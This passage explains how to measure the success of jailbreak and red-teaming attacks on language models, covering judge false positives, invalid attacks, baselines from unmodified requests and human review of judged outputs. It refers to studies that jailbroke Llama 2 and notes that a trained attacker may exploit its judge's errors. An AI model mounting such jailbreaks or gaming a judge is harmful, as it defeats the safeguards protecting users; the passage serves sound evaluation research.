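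Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without changing the wording, and sampled 100 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for every request under the phrase search, for 50% of requests under StrongREJECT's instructions, and for about 42% in an informal manual review. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.7% per reply would be enough to produce the 50% figure without any real success. The manual review suggests that most of these successes were real, but one author made those judgments without fixed criteria.

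In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with up to 10,000 attempts per request looked strongest before correction and weakest afterwards. The correction multiplies the judged success rate by the share of accepted replies that people consider harmful. For single attempts, dividing the result by the judge's sensitivity would also account for the successes the judge missed. In the first example, 23.5% × 19% gives about 4.5%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the true rate of 5%.

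### Counting invalid attacks

A study also has to decide how to treat attacks that fail a validity check, such as Tava's requirement that an attack be 20 to 1,500 characters long. Suppose an attacker writes 100 attacks. Forty are invalid, and 12 of the other 60 succeed. The judge classifies the valid attacks correctly but would wrongly count ten of the invalid ones as successes.

| Treatment of invalid attacks | Successes | Attacks counted | Success rate |
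|---|---|---|---|
| Let the judge score them | 22 | 100 | 22% |
| Count them as failures | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| Drop them | 12 | 60 | 20% |
| Resample until 100 are valid | about 20 | 100 | about 20% |

A success rate that counts invalid attacks as failures measures how often the attacker produces a useful attack. If invalid attacks are dropped, the rate covers only valid attacks, which can make an attacker look strong even if it rarely writes a valid one. Resampling hides the same weakness unless the study also reports the extra attempts, about 67 in this example.

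Dropping invalid attacks and resampling them can give very different success rates when some behaviours produce more invalid attacks than others. Suppose the attacker writes 50 attacks on each of two behaviours. On one, all 50 are valid and 5 succeed. On the other, only 10 are valid, but 7 of those succeed. Dropping the invalid ones gives 12 successes out of 60, or 20%. Resampling until each behaviour has 50 valid attacks would give about 40%, because the behaviour with the higher success rate would then count as much as the other.

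Reviewing the rejected attacks would show whether the validity check is discarding short attacks that really work.

### Telling the cases apart

A low score is hard to interpret without knowing what a simple attack would achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request to a Llama 2 model 50 times, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response judged a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison scored 88% with about as many attempts, though with a different judge. If a trained attacker does no better than the unmodified requests with the same number of attempts, its low score is poor evidence that the target is safe.

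The table shows how other results can help to explain a score.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The training judge accepts many short attacks, but a second judge and human reviewers reject them | Judge errors have inflated the success rate |
| Human reviewers confirm that the short attacks work | The target has a real weakness |
| Few attacks succeed, many are invalid or repetitive, and unmodified requests do as well | The attacker is weak, so the score may understate the target's vulnerability |
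| Valid, varied attacks fail, as do other attacks that work on similar targets | The target probably resists this kind of attack |

The second judge should play no part in training. If the training judge's success rate rises while the second judge's does not, the attacker may be exploiting the training judge's errors. A constant gap between the two rates may only mean that the judges define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues recommend separating the judge that guides an attack from the one that scores the final result, although in their own study the same Qwen model helped create two of the attacks and then scored them.

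Judges can agree and still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that the three other judges all classified wrongly. A judge that compares the reply with the assigned behaviour is a useful check on one that reads only the reply, but both may make the same mistakes.

Human reviewers should therefore examine some accepted and some rejected attacks in each length band, without seeing the judge's verdict. This gives separate error rates for short and long attacks. If the judge accepted 20 of 100 short attacks that reviewers found had failed, its estimated false-positive rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Estimating sensitivity takes more work when real successes are rare. At a true success rate of 5%, reviewers would need to read about 1,000 randomly chosen attacks to find 50 successes.

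An overall agreement rate is less informative because it doesn't separate false positives from missed successes. In *SIRAJ* (2025), which trained a model to attack AI agents, the judge agreed with people on 94 of 100 cases. The six disagreements could all be false positives, all missed successes or a mixture, so the judged success rate in that sample could be up to six percentage points too high or too low.

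*SIRAJ* also reports the diversity of its attacks. Wan and colleagues found that 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed reported a success rate, but only 11 measured diversity and 9 measured text quality. For a trained attacker, the most useful additional measures would be the share of successes and failures in each length band, the share of invalid attacks, and the success rates for one attempt and for several.
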